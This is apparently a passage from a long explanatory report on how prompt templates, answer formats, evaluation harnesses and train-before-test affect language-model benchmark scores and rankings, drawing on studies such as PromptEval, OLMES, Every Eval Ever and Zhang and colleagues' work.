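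The difference between two models' mean scores includes the sampling error of both. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across templates, the difference has a standard error of 1.9 points after 5 templates and 0.9 after 20. The error after 5 templates is nearly as large as the two-point advantage model P gets from its template, so five draws could leave much of that advantage in place or even reverse it. Giving both models the same templates reduces this error only if they tend to score higher on the same ones, and Maia Polo and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models in which templates worked best.

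Lior and colleagues propose using a small reference model to choose the number of templates. The evaluator runs it on 100 prompts and finds the smallest sample whose mean score is reliably within one point of the mean over all 100. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many prompts as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, so the number chosen with the smaller model was also enough for the larger one.

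The recipe has two weaknesses. It treats the mean over 100 prompts as the true value, so for a model as sensitive as the one in the bottom row it would give about 58 templates instead of 138. It also applies its tolerance of 0.01 to the variance, which never exceeds 0.0051 in the paper. Even an estimate of zero would fall within that tolerance, so the recipe does not ensure a reliable estimate of the spread.

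An evaluator who needs only the mean can estimate it with much less compute by drawing a new template for every question. Mizrahi and colleagues did this for four OpenAI models and repeated it 20 times. On a 1,000-question test, even a single pass would have a standard error of at most 1.6 points from the draw, because the effects of 1,000 separate draws largely cancel out. An ordinary run with one template takes about as much compute but would leave the full 7.1 points in the sensitive case. In the OpenAI experiment, scores with the original instructions were above the estimated average in 72.5% of cases, and for davinci, the oldest model, they were 21 points higher on average.

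### A hundred templates for the price of two

The spread of scores across templates is harder to estimate from few responses. Running 100 templates on MMLU's 14,000 questions takes 1.4 million responses. Maia Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval, which uses as few as 28,000, the equivalent of two ordinary runs. They analyzed each subject separately, so 28,000 responses give each template about five questions per subject. A plain average over five questions can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, which would make the templates look far more different than they are.

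PromptEval instead borrows a model from educational testing. In its basic form, every template *i* has a value θᵢ for how much it helps and every question *j* has a difficulty βⱼ:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

The evaluator spreads the available runs evenly over templates and questions, then fits the θ and β values to the marks. If a template got three questions right that most other templates got wrong, its θ goes up by more than if it had got three easy ones right. For each template, PromptEval keeps the real marks, fills in the missing ones with predicted probabilities, and averages them all. This gives 100 estimated scores, from which the evaluator can read the median or any other percentile. More elaborate versions also use features of the templates, such as whether they contain a colon, so that the marks for one template also affect the estimates for similar ones.

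The method clearly outperformed plain averages on MMLU and two other benchmarks. With 200 responses per task, it estimated the median accurately and in most cases saved more than 99% of the computing. It needed more responses to estimate the extremes, including the worst case. The formula also assumes that each response is marked either right or wrong, and Lior and colleagues object that this limits its use for written text. In one experiment, Maia Polo and colleagues handled this by treating scores above one half as right.

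In their full MMLU results, the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart within a single subject. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the differences were relatively small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first of 15 models under every template. Randomization therefore matters more for a single subject than for a broad suite, provided nobody has picked the suite's templates to raise scores.

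### A Finnish suite with ten prompts per task

Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025), in *FIN-bench-v2*, built multiple prompts into a benchmark suite from the start. Most of its tasks come in both cloze and lettered form, and people wrote five wordings of each. The suite reports the average over the wordings. Four instruction-tuned models with 17 to 70 billion active parameters took the tests, and many tasks gave similar scores under all five wordings. Others did not:

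| Task | What changed | Scores without solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Belebele (reading), lettered | Wording | About 37% to 57%, averaged over the models |
| ScandiSent (sentiment) | Cloze or lettered | Every model above 92% in both |
| ARC-Challenge | Cloze to lettered | Gemma 3 27B rose from 57% to 70% |
| Analogies | Cloze to lettered | Poro 34B fell from 87% to 53% |
| GoldenSwag | Cloze to lettered | Every model fell from above 60% to near chance |

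On GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, scores averaged over all five lettered wordings were still near chance, so adding more such wordings would have given a precise but misleading result. Adding one solved example made the lettered scores at least as high as the cloze scores for the three models other than Poro 34B. The near-chance scores evidently understated how many questions the models could answer correctly.

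Including a single example in the prompt does not always raise scores. On a Finnish reading test with written answers, it roughly doubled the scores of Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Scout but cut Llama Poro 2's from 0.31 to 0.16. Randomization should therefore cover the number of examples as well as the wording.

### What randomizing leaves in the score

How much of model P's ten-point lead in the invented comparison survives depends on which templates are in the draw. The table shows what each source adds to the lead:

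| Templates used | Template match | Task familiarity | Lost in extraction | P's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lettered template that suits P | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Many lettered templates | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Half lettered, half cloze | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

The last row assumes that the two models are equally used to cloze questions and that likelihood scoring loses no answers.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the newer models' lead on MMLU almost vanished when the questions were in cloze form. Averaging over lettered templates alone would presumably have preserved most of that lead.

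Mixing the two forms shrinks the lead, but it does not settle how large the lead should be. P would lead by 7.2 points on a set with 90% lettered templates and by 4 on an even mix, so the lead now depends partly on the evaluator's choice of set, as it did before on the choice of template. The mix also averages two different measurements. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) goes further by putting the same question in lettered, true-or-false, fill-in and open-ended form. Reporting the forms separately would at least let readers see which form a lead depends on.

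Randomizing the tested model's prompt also doesn't remove the effect of the judge's prompt when another model grades the answers. Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of its judging instructions, and its ranking of four models changed in 36% of them.

### Training on many formats

A developer's obvious response to randomized formats is to train on many templates instead of one. This need not take more computing, because the same practice questions can rotate through different layouts. If the benchmark reports a mean, raising scores under most templates is enough, even if the model remains sensitive to layout. Ordinary instruction tuning already does this. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* summarizes earlier work as finding that such tuning raises average performance but leaves most of the sensitivity to prompts.

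Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared training methods meant to make models less sensitive to the prompt. These methods did better than standard fine-tuning or putting solved examples in the prompt, but the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40% to 57% of performance. For a model scoring around 60%, that would be 24 to 34 points.

The simplest method often worked as well as the specialized ones or better. It uses one template for every example in a batch, the set of examples used for a single weight update, and another template for the next batch. Two recent alternatives penalize the model for treating equivalent prompts differently. The penalties reduced the quantity they targeted, but the improvement did not generalize. Sadrieh and Štefánik think that mixing templates within a batch makes training reconcile conflicting adjustments instead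 of finding one that works for every prompt.

The evidence suggests that ordinary tuning mainly raises scores, while training on varied templates can also reduce sensitivity, though far from completely. To confirm that tuning reduced sensitivity, researchers need to test the same model before and after. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) points out that if they compare a tuned model with a different, untuned one, the tuned model may have been less sensitive to begin with.

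An evaluator might welcome this kind of training, since a model that can handle any layout is more useful than one that needs a particular layout. But the comparison between models is still unequal. If P's developer trains on 50 lettered templates and Q's trains on none, a randomized test will measure P's extra practice more precisely than a single template would.

### Secret and newly drawn templates

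Keeping the templates secret prevents developers from training on the exact wording. This may matter, because Mizrahi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sun and colleagues in which models did better on instructions they had seen in training than on new paraphrases. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the result. The reports on LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini did not disclose their evaluation instructions, which Mizrahi and colleagues say makes the published scores harder to compare.

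New templates do not make rankings stable either. Sun and colleagues had people write 7 to 12 new instructions for each of 14 tasks after the tested models had been trained. Mizrahi and colleagues measured how well the resulting rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.32 to 0.91 depending on the task. Leaked instructions are therefore not the main reason rankings change with the prompt, and an evaluator who uses new templates still needs many of them.

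A better arrangement might be to publish the rules that generate the templates, then draw and publish the templates themselves only after developers have submitted their models. Developers could still train on the general style, but not pick a favorable template or train on the final selection. Anyone could rerun the test afterwards.

Each new draw would shift the scores a little. With 20 templates and a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between models tested in separate rounds would have a standard error of about 0.9 points from the templates alone. Evaluators who want to rank close competitors should therefore rerun the older models on the new draw. This is easy with open-weight models but harder with models that run on a company's own servers, because the company can see every prompt the evaluator sends and may change the model between rounds.

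## Does a standardized harness remove the advantage?

An evaluator can test every model with the same fixed setup. Developers then cannot choose a template that favors their own model, and scores from different papers become comparable, as long as everyone follows that setup down to details such as spacing.

### Same test, different scores

Gu and colleagues proposed OLMES because published scores for the same model on the same test often disagreed. These are scores on ARC-Challenge, in percent:

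| Model | Open LLM Leaderboard | Llama 2 paper | Llama 3 model card | OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 45.9 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 49.4 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | | 78.6 | 79.3 |
| *Format* | *Cloze* | *Cloze* | *Lettered* | *Better of the two* |
| *Solved examples* | *25* | *0* | *25* | *5* |

Llama 3 8B scores about the same as Llama 2 13B on the leaderboard but leads it by 11 points on the model card. Both results are labeled 25-shot ARC-Challenge, but the leaderboard prompt leaves out the answer options, while the model card prompt lists them with letters.

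Model announcements in September 2026 had the same problem. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) found that many of the scores they listed for rival models came from public leaderboards or other companies' announcements. On AutomationBench, a test for agents, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus 5 leads in both tables, but a table that took Opus 5's score from Anthropic and Sol's from Meta would put Sol about 20 points ahead.

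Marie doesn't object to reusing a score from an identical setup. The comparison is unfair when a new model is tested with a freshly tuned setup and the highest reasoning effort, then compared with competing models' older scores from weaker settings.

### What OLMES prescribes

Using a well-known harness does not settle the choice of prompt template and answer format. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness supports several setups and lets the user choose. HELM runs many models in one setup, with at most 1,000 questions per test. Inspect provides shared code for querying models, handling errors and keeping logs, along with many ready-made benchmarks.

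Gu and colleagues complain that such packages often come with no reasons for their defaults, so other researchers don't follow them. The packages also differ from each other. In *SafetyRepro*, one model's TruthfulQA scores varied by up to 22 points across the three packages.

OLMES prescribes the whole setup for ten multiple-choice tests:

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Questions | The test set if its answers are public, otherwise the validation set; a fixed sample of 1,000 if there are more than 1,500, except on MMLU |
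| Template | "Question:" and "Answer:", with a few listed exceptions, such as "Goal:" for a test about physical tasks |
| Instructions | None, apart from MMLU's original subject line |
| Solved examples | The same five for every model, with a blank line between them |
| Formulation | Cloze and lettered, keeping the higher score |
| Length normalization | One rule per test |
| Prompt length | At most 2,048 tokens |
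| Model | Its default numerical precision |

The standard's restriction to one normalization rule per test lowered cloze scores by at most 1.1 points compared with choosing the best rule for each model. The restriction therefore prevents cherry-picking with little effect on scores.

The choice between cloze and letter formats matters more. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of the 15 models scored close to chance with letters but above it in cloze form. But Llama 3 70B scored 69.0% in cloze form and 93.7% with letters.

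Keeping the higher score lets each model be judged in the format where it does better, but models that have practiced answering with letters still have an advantage. A model with the same knowledge as Llama 3 70B that had never learned to answer with letters would get only its cloze score, perhaps 25 points lower. The two Llama 2 models in the first table show a smaller effect. The larger one leads by 6 points on the leaderboard's cloze test and by 13 under OLMES, which scores the larger model with letters and the smaller one in cloze form.

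Another of the paper's results shows how much scores may depend on training, which OLMES does not standardize. On the same CommonsenseQA test, OLMo-7B-0424 scored 85.8% and Llama 3 70B scored 83.2%, although the Llama model is ten times as large and leads by 27 points on ARC-Challenge. The OLMo developers had mixed instruction data into the model's pretraining, and some of it may have resembled CommonsenseQA.

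OLMES also covers only multiple-choice tests and is meant mainly for base models. Gu and colleagues leave written answers, including rules for extracting them, to future work. In the cybersecurity audit, those parts of the setup caused some of the largest errors.

### Recording a setup instead of prescribing it

Another approach is to let evaluators use any setup but ask them to document it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common format for benchmark results and a public database that collects them. By May 2026, the database held over 200,000 results from 31 reporting formats. Software converts logs from lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect, which use incompatible formats, into the common format.

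Each record has up to five blocks. An invented record for model P's score of 69% might contain:

| Block | What it covers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test and where the result comes from | The developer, in a launch announcement |
| Model | Which model it was and how the evaluator ran it | Model P, through the developer's own service |
| Configuration | Settings such as temperature and length limit | Temperature 0, length limit unknown |
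| Result | What the number measures | Accuracy, where higher is better |
| Responses (optional) | Prompts, outputs and individual marks | Not available |

The database accepts incomplete records because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, it also shows conflicting results side by side, such as LLaMA-65B's two MMLU scores.

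What a reader can correct depends on what the record contains. Sometimes arithmetic is enough. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = e^(total prediction error / number of units)

Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on the same text, although the total error is the same. The two figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word, and a reader who knows that ratio can convert one into the other, since 5.47^1.28 ≈ 8.8.

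No formula converts a cloze score into a score on lettered answers. If the record includes the model's written responses, a reader can apply a different extraction rule, as Verma did with the GSM8K answers. But someone has to run the model again to find out how it would have done with another template.

Even a detailed record may not be enough to reproduce a result. Batzner and colleagues repeated 14 of HELM's tests on three models. On one test, the order of rows in the dataset had changed, so the new run used entirely different questions from the official run. On another, HELM's official responses for the Pythia model were blank and scored zero, while the new run produced text that scored low. The researchers could find these faults because both runs had saved individual responses.

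Most published results have far less documentation. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 100,000 results from the same database in *Evaluation Cards* and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had reported the same result, the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Some of the missing settings may be in papers that nobody has transcribed.

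Only 1.8% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one organization. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

Documentation can't correct for everything a developer did before the final run. A developer could try ten templates, publish the best result, and fill in every field truthfully without readers knowing that the result was the best of ten. A record of the test also doesn't show how much the model was trained on the format.

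### What official guidance recommends

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until March 31. The draft describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. A later NIST draft moves further from a single standard. It helps organizations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

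*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's AI 800-2 draft and gives more specific advice. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The paper recommends always marking responses by the same rules for every model. It allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability.

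An evaluator who tunes prompts should use different questions for tuning and for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, with a handful set aside for early experiments. This split would not work well for small benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the final test would have only 40 to 59. A score near 77% would then have a standard error of about six points, twice that of the full benchmark.

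The guide also recommends recording the settings that the evaluator tried and rejected, which would show whether a reported score came from the best of ten settings. It warns that training on a benchmark's contents or format can raise scores and suggests keeping the questions or answers private.

### A shared template is also a fixed target

A standardized harness stops evaluators from choosing their own template, but the template it uses will still suit some models better than others, as the bare question did in Liu and colleagues' tests. Agent harnesses can even affect two models from the same developer differently. Batzner and colleagues report that switching from the CORE-Agent harness to Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard substantially raised accuracy for one of two models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and lowered it for the other.

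This problem is probably small for the tests that OLMES covers. Gu and colleagues found that scores stayed stable when they made small changes to the wording or the solved examples within OLMES's recommendations.

In the invented comparison, a standardized harness that uses likelihood scoring would remove the three points of P's lead that come from lost answers. The two points from template match could disappear, stay or grow, depending on which template the harness uses. The five points from practice would remain if the questions have lettered answer options.

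Publishing the standard also shows developers exactly which format to train for, and they can do so without breaking any of the harness's rules. Training on even two dozen formats can take less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. Developers have more reason to do this when a standard is widely used, because one round of training raises the model's score wherever people use it.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, adding the exact test prompts to the training data raised MMLU scores far less than adding questions from the training set did. The prompts helped more on tests where they included worked reasoning. For multiple-choice tests with lettered answers, the main concern is therefore general practice with such questions, which a developer could give a model even if the template were secret.

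### Hidden templates, new versions and two scores

Keeping the template secret would defeat much of the purpose of a standard, because outsiders could not run the same test on their own models. Hiding the questions instead avoids part of this problem, because the evaluator can still publish the template and code. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes an official program that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that process both images and text. Hidden questions protect against memorization, but developers can still tune their models to the test's format.

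Changing the template periodically makes training for one exact layout less useful, though general practice with the same kind of question would still help. The evaluator then has to rerun older models. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, did this when it expanded its tasks and moved to Inspect. The International Network's guide recommends version numbers that distinguish major changes to a test from small fixes, so readers know which scores they can compare.

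Reporting cloze and lettered scores separately shows the effect of practice more clearly. OLMES already runs both formats and marks which one produced the published score, so publishing both scores would require no further testing.

Comparing formats also has limits. Cloze scores level off for strong models, so a gap between the formats does not always come from practice. Many commercial models can't be scored with cloze at all because they do not provide probabilities.

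### Comparing models and finding their limits

For agents, the choice of harness also depends on the claim an evaluator wants to make. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, distinguishes between comparing systems and estimating what one system can do:

| | Comparison | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A outperforms B under shared conditions | A can complete this kind of task |
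| Harness | The same one for both, or a fixed set chosen in advance | The strongest that a capable user could reasonably use |
| Tasks, scoring and budget | The same for both | Suited to the capability being tested |
| Main risk | The harness may understate a model's ability | Better tools may look like a better model |

The company also asks for strong attacks when evaluators test a model's safeguards, since an expert attacker could build a special harness.

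A standard harness can understate a model's ability by leaving out something the model needs for long tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, as the ARC-AGI-3 adapter does. A low token limit can also understate ability. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Results were still rising at the highest limit, so a score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do.

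A small invented example shows why one harness cannot serve both purposes. Suppose two models get these scores:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 62 | 55 | 62 |
| Model Y | 50 | 65 | 65 |

A controlled comparison runs both models in the same harness and takes the difference between their scores. X leads by 12 points in harness 1, and Y leads by 10 in harness 2. An estimate of capability instead compares each model's highest score in any harness, which puts Y ahead by three points. A single harness could provide both measurements only if it were the best one for both X and Y.

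Comparing the best scores is useful for a customer who can choose any harness, but the result depends on how much work went into each harness. If Y's developer spent a year building harness 2 and nobody did the same for X, the three-point lead may come from that work. OpenAI therefore recommends labeling this a comparison of systems or of results under strong elicitation (a setup designed to bring out each model's best performance). It also concedes that building the best harness for every model and task is currently impractical.

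OpenAI has a commercial interest in which harness evaluators use. It asks those who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, and suggests the open-source Codex CLI as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents from different developers. The baseline is reasonable if customers use the models in Codex. But using Codex as the shared harness could favor OpenAI's models if they were trained with its tools. OpenAI also benefits when evaluators use settings that raise its scores, as its complaint about ARC-AGI-3 two months later illustrates.

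The developer has conflicting interests, because stronger testing can also reveal dangerous abilities that delay a release. Epoch AI, which does not sell models, makes the same distinction. The distinction is sound, but the developer of a competing model should not choose the shared harness.

Evaluators could compare models more fairly by running each one in every major developer's harness and in an independent one, then publishing all the scores. With five developers and one model each, this would take 30 runs instead of five. Long agent tasks could make that expensive, but readers would see whether the top model still leads outside its own developer's harness.

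## Does equal preparation remove the advantage?

In *train-before-test*, the evaluator gives every model the same training on the task before testing it. This changes the models, whereas random templates and fixed harnesses change only the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues introduced train-before-test in their study of 56 models, where it removed nearly all of the newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K.

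The essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares the problem to choosing between a weaker student who crammed for an exam and a better one who did not. Choosing the better student requires adjusting for preparation. An evaluator cannot undo a model's practice but can give the other models some practice too.

As in the 56-model study, this relies on practice eventually ceasing to help. Suppose familiarity can add at most 10 points to a score, and the training covers a share *s* of the distance between each model and that ceiling. Then:

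remaining gap = (1 − s) × original gap

For P and Q, the points from familiarity would be:

| Share of the distance covered | P | Q | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 50% | 9 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 8.6 | 1 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the practice questions use the test's own template, the training should also shrink the parts of P's lead that come from template match and lost answers. But the calculation assumes that both models have the same ceiling and that training closes the same share of each model's gap to it. A model that learns more from the same examples would gain a new advantage.

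### Training 61 models for 24 benchmarks

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) is the largest test of the method. The study covers 61 open models from six families, all released before 2025, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the 24 benchmarks were multiple choice, on subjects such as commonsense, science and medicine. Only GSM8K and NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions, required a written answer.

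The procedure had four steps:

1. The researchers took up to 50,000 training questions from a benchmark and kept up to 1,000 others for validation.
2. They trained each model on those questions for five passes, separately at three learning rates (sizes of weight adjustment). They used LoRA, a method that freezes the model's own weights and trains a small number of added ones.
3. They kept the version with the best validation score.
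4. They ran that version on up to 10,000 test questions, without solved examples in the prompt.

This produced 1,464 tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark. Trying three learning rates for each required at least 4,392 training runs, or about 6,100 if the researchers tried every rate both with and without a chat template for the 24 instruction-tuned models.

The choice of benchmarks could have affected the result. Zhang and colleagues dropped 13 of the 37 benchmarks in EleutherAI's harness that had at least 1,000 training examples. Seven required written answers, which take more computing and are too hard for the smallest models. They dropped another five because more than a fifth of the models did not improve with training, which may make the method look slightly better than it is. The last was Paws-EN, whose ranking of models before training ran opposite to those of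 almost all the other benchmarks, probably because of an odd prompt template. Keeping it would have made ordinary testing look worse, so dropping it makes the method's advantage look smaller.

### How much the rankings agree

The study used Kendall's tau to measure agreement between rankings. Suppose one test ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Of the six pairs, four are in the same order on both tests and two are reversed, so tau is (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33. If training puts C ahead of D on both tests, only A and B remain reversed, and tau rises to (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

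The average tau across the 276 pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after training, and tau rose for 274 of them. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, and two typical benchmarks ordered about 440 of these differently before training and about 220 afterwards. Close scores explain little of the increase, because agreement still rose from 0.58 to 0.77 when Zhang and colleagues counted statistically insignificant differences as ties.

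NQ-Open changed the most, and its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Qwen1.5-14B ranked about 50th on it before training, just below a 335-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and about 14th afterwards. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B rose from about 24th to 4th, right behind its base model. The two versions share their pretraining, so they probably stored much the same facts and differed mainly in how they answered.

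Agreement between the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, also rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Wang and Heckel's version, which needs no training set, produced a similar increase.

Putting five solved examples in the prompt, without training, raised the overall average to 0.61. This gain was more than a third as large as the gain from training and took much less work.

Zhang and colleagues also examined how well a single number per model could account for all 24 scores. Their method, principal component analysis, finds a number *g* for each model *j* and a weight *w* for each benchmark *i* that together fit the scores as closely as possible:

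scoreᵢⱼ ≈ averageᵢ + wᵢ · gⱼ

A single factor explained 70% of the variance before training and 86% afterwards. Among the Qwen models alone, its share rose from 74% to 93%. Models with more pretraining compute tend to score higher on this factor. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it dominates a model's *potential*, meaning how well the model can perform after training.

### Did training remove a distortion or a real difference?

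Rankings would agree more across tests if training had removed unequal practice, but also if it had removed real specialties. For example, suppose two models have similar general ability, but one was pretrained on a lot of medical text and the other on a lot of physics. Each would lead in its own subject. After both trained on 50,000 medical practice questions, they would score about the same on the medical test, and training on physics questions would similarly even out their physics scores.

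Tau would rise whether the practice taught the models only how to answer by letter or taught them medicine and physics. In the first case, the original leads were artifacts. In the second, the models had differed in a way that matters to a hospital, and the evaluator has trained that difference away.

A model should need far less training than five passes over up to 50,000 questions on the subject to learn that a letter follows "Answer:". The study did not run the cleaner experiment of training the models on the same layouts with unrelated content to see how much of the improvement remained.

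The paper does include evidence that the new rankings are not simply a product of the training. The researchers measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and research abstracts from 2025. None of the models could have seen these texts in pretraining, and the measure involves no questions or answer options. Before any training, the perplexity rankings agreed only moderately with the benchmark rankings, with an average tau of 0.48. For base models, the same perplexity rankings agreed well with the benchmark rankings after training, with a tau of 0.78.

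The training therefore seems to have revealed an existing ranking. The agreement is good evidence that the training didn't merely favor models that happen to respond well to LoRA. It is weaker evidence about specialties, because perplexity on general text would hardly reflect an advantage in medicine. Both measures also improve with pretraining compute, so some of the agreement may arise only because bigger models do better at everything.

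For instruction-tuned models, the corresponding tau was only 0.51. Instruction tuning tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text while raising its benchmark scores, which weakens the correlation between the two.

The evaluation software also caused a problem in the perplexity comparison. EleutherAI's software splits long documents into pieces, but Gemma models do badly unless every input starts with a special token. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model appeared to predict Wikipedia about 18 times worse than a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Zhang and colleagues left the Gemma models out.

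### Models of the same size

The largest model in the study has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, so many of the 1,830 comparisons are lopsided. Agreement was much lower among models of similar size:

| Parameters | Average tau before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
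| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Training increased agreement between benchmarks in every group, but sometimes only slightly. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two typical benchmarks still ranked about 36% of model pairs differently after training, down from about 40%. Zhang and colleagues expected lower agreement among models of similar size, since size is the main thing that separates the models. But people often use leaderboards to choose between such models, so the overall figure of 0.76 overstates the agreement they can expect.

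The remaining disagreement could come from noise, incomplete training or real specialties that the training did not fully erase. Wang and Heckel's results suggest that some real differences survive, since the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead after equal preparation.

Agreement rose most in the Pythia family, whose average tau went from 0.25 to 0.88 after training. Pythia's developers trained all eight models on the same data, so different exposure to test-like questions cannot explain why their rankings disagreed at first. More likely, many of the models scored near chance, where the order is mostly luck, and training raised their scores enough for the tests to distinguish them. If so, training made the tests more informative rather than removing an unfair advantage.

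Agreement also does not show that the benchmarks measure the right thing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate*, which discusses benchmarks in general, distinguishes whether a test orders models correctly, whether the level of its scores means anything, and whether it measures the intended ability. Tau concerns only the order. Twenty-four tests could agree perfectly because they all reward the same narrow skill, such as learning quickly from multiple-choice questions.

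### Leaked questions

Equal practice does not cancel the advantage of having seen the test. Suppose model P has memorized the answers to 10% of the questions and would otherwise get half of those wrong. It gains five percentage points that model Q cannot get from practice on other questions. Training both models may make the leak harder to notice, because people would mistake P's remaining lead for ability.

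Leaked benchmark items are a problem for some models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced almost all of HumanEval. An evaluator would need to replace leaked items before training the models, or at least check for leaks separately.

### Finding the right practice questions

Many benchmarks have no training questions. AIME has no official training set, and Wang and Heckel note that building one for their medical test would require expensive work by specialists. MMLU has a training set, but it is largely reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues recommend that new benchmarks come with training data. This would also make it easier for developers to train their models for the test in advance, though that should matter less if every model gets the training anyway.

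When there is no official training set, the evaluator has to choose one, and the choice can change the score a lot, as it did when Wang and Heckel compared four sources of worked solutions. They trained only one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so their result shows that the score depends on the data but not how the ranking of models would change. The ranking might be more stable than the scores if every model gained or lost a similar amount. It would be less stable if one developer had already used the chosen dataset.

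An evaluator who picks the training data can favor a model through that choice, much as they could by picking a template. Publishing the dataset and training recipe in advance would reduce this risk. Running the comparison with two or three datasets would show whether the ranking depends on which one is used.

### What the evaluator pays

A full-sized training run makes five passes over 50,000 questions, so it processes 250,000, while the test has at most 10,000. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running a model. If the questions are equally long and the test needs one pass per question, the training run takes about 75 times as much computing as the test. Trying three learning rates raises that to about 225 times. The real figure is often lower because some training sets are much smaller and LoRA skips some of the computation.

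Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators could run fewer benchmarks, since a ranking on one carries over to the others. That is reasonable for comparing a 1-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, but much less convincing for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, whose rankings still often differed between benchmarks.

Fewer training steps or a better selection of data might produce the same rankings. Zhang calls this an open question in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, a 2026 blog post about the study.

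### Closed models and agents

All 61 models have public weights. Many of the best-known commercial models do not, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some providers do not make fine-tuning easy. They blame the providers for this and hope the method will give them a reason to change.

Where companies offer fine-tuning, an evaluator could send each of them the same questions, but could not confirm that the models had received equal practice, because each company controls its training method and may not disclose the details. The practical substitute is to put solved examples in the prompt, which requires no access to the weights. However, these examples gave a much smaller improvement than fine-tuning in the study, and models that already follow instructions well may gain little from them.

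Equal preparation is harder still for agents, and Zhang and colleagues did not test any. A practice question for an agent is a task with its own files, tools and automatic checks, and reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each one. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 runs at maximum effort cost at least $17,000, and they involved no training.

Practice could also defeat the purpose of the test. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are meant to be unfamiliar, so training agents on similar games would change what the benchmark measures. Practice is more promising for programming agents. Every model could practice with the same tools on one set of repositories and be tested on others, which would reduce the advantage of a model already trained by its developer in a particular harness.

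### Potential and the finished product

Even a fair measure of potential may not be what a reader needs. On NQ-Open, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B ranked about 24th as released and 4th after training, so a company that used it as released would get the lower-ranked version. Zhang recommends ordinary scores for people who will use a model unchanged and adjusted scores for people who plan to fine-tune it. Developers can also use the adjusted scores to choose between versions of a model during pretraining.

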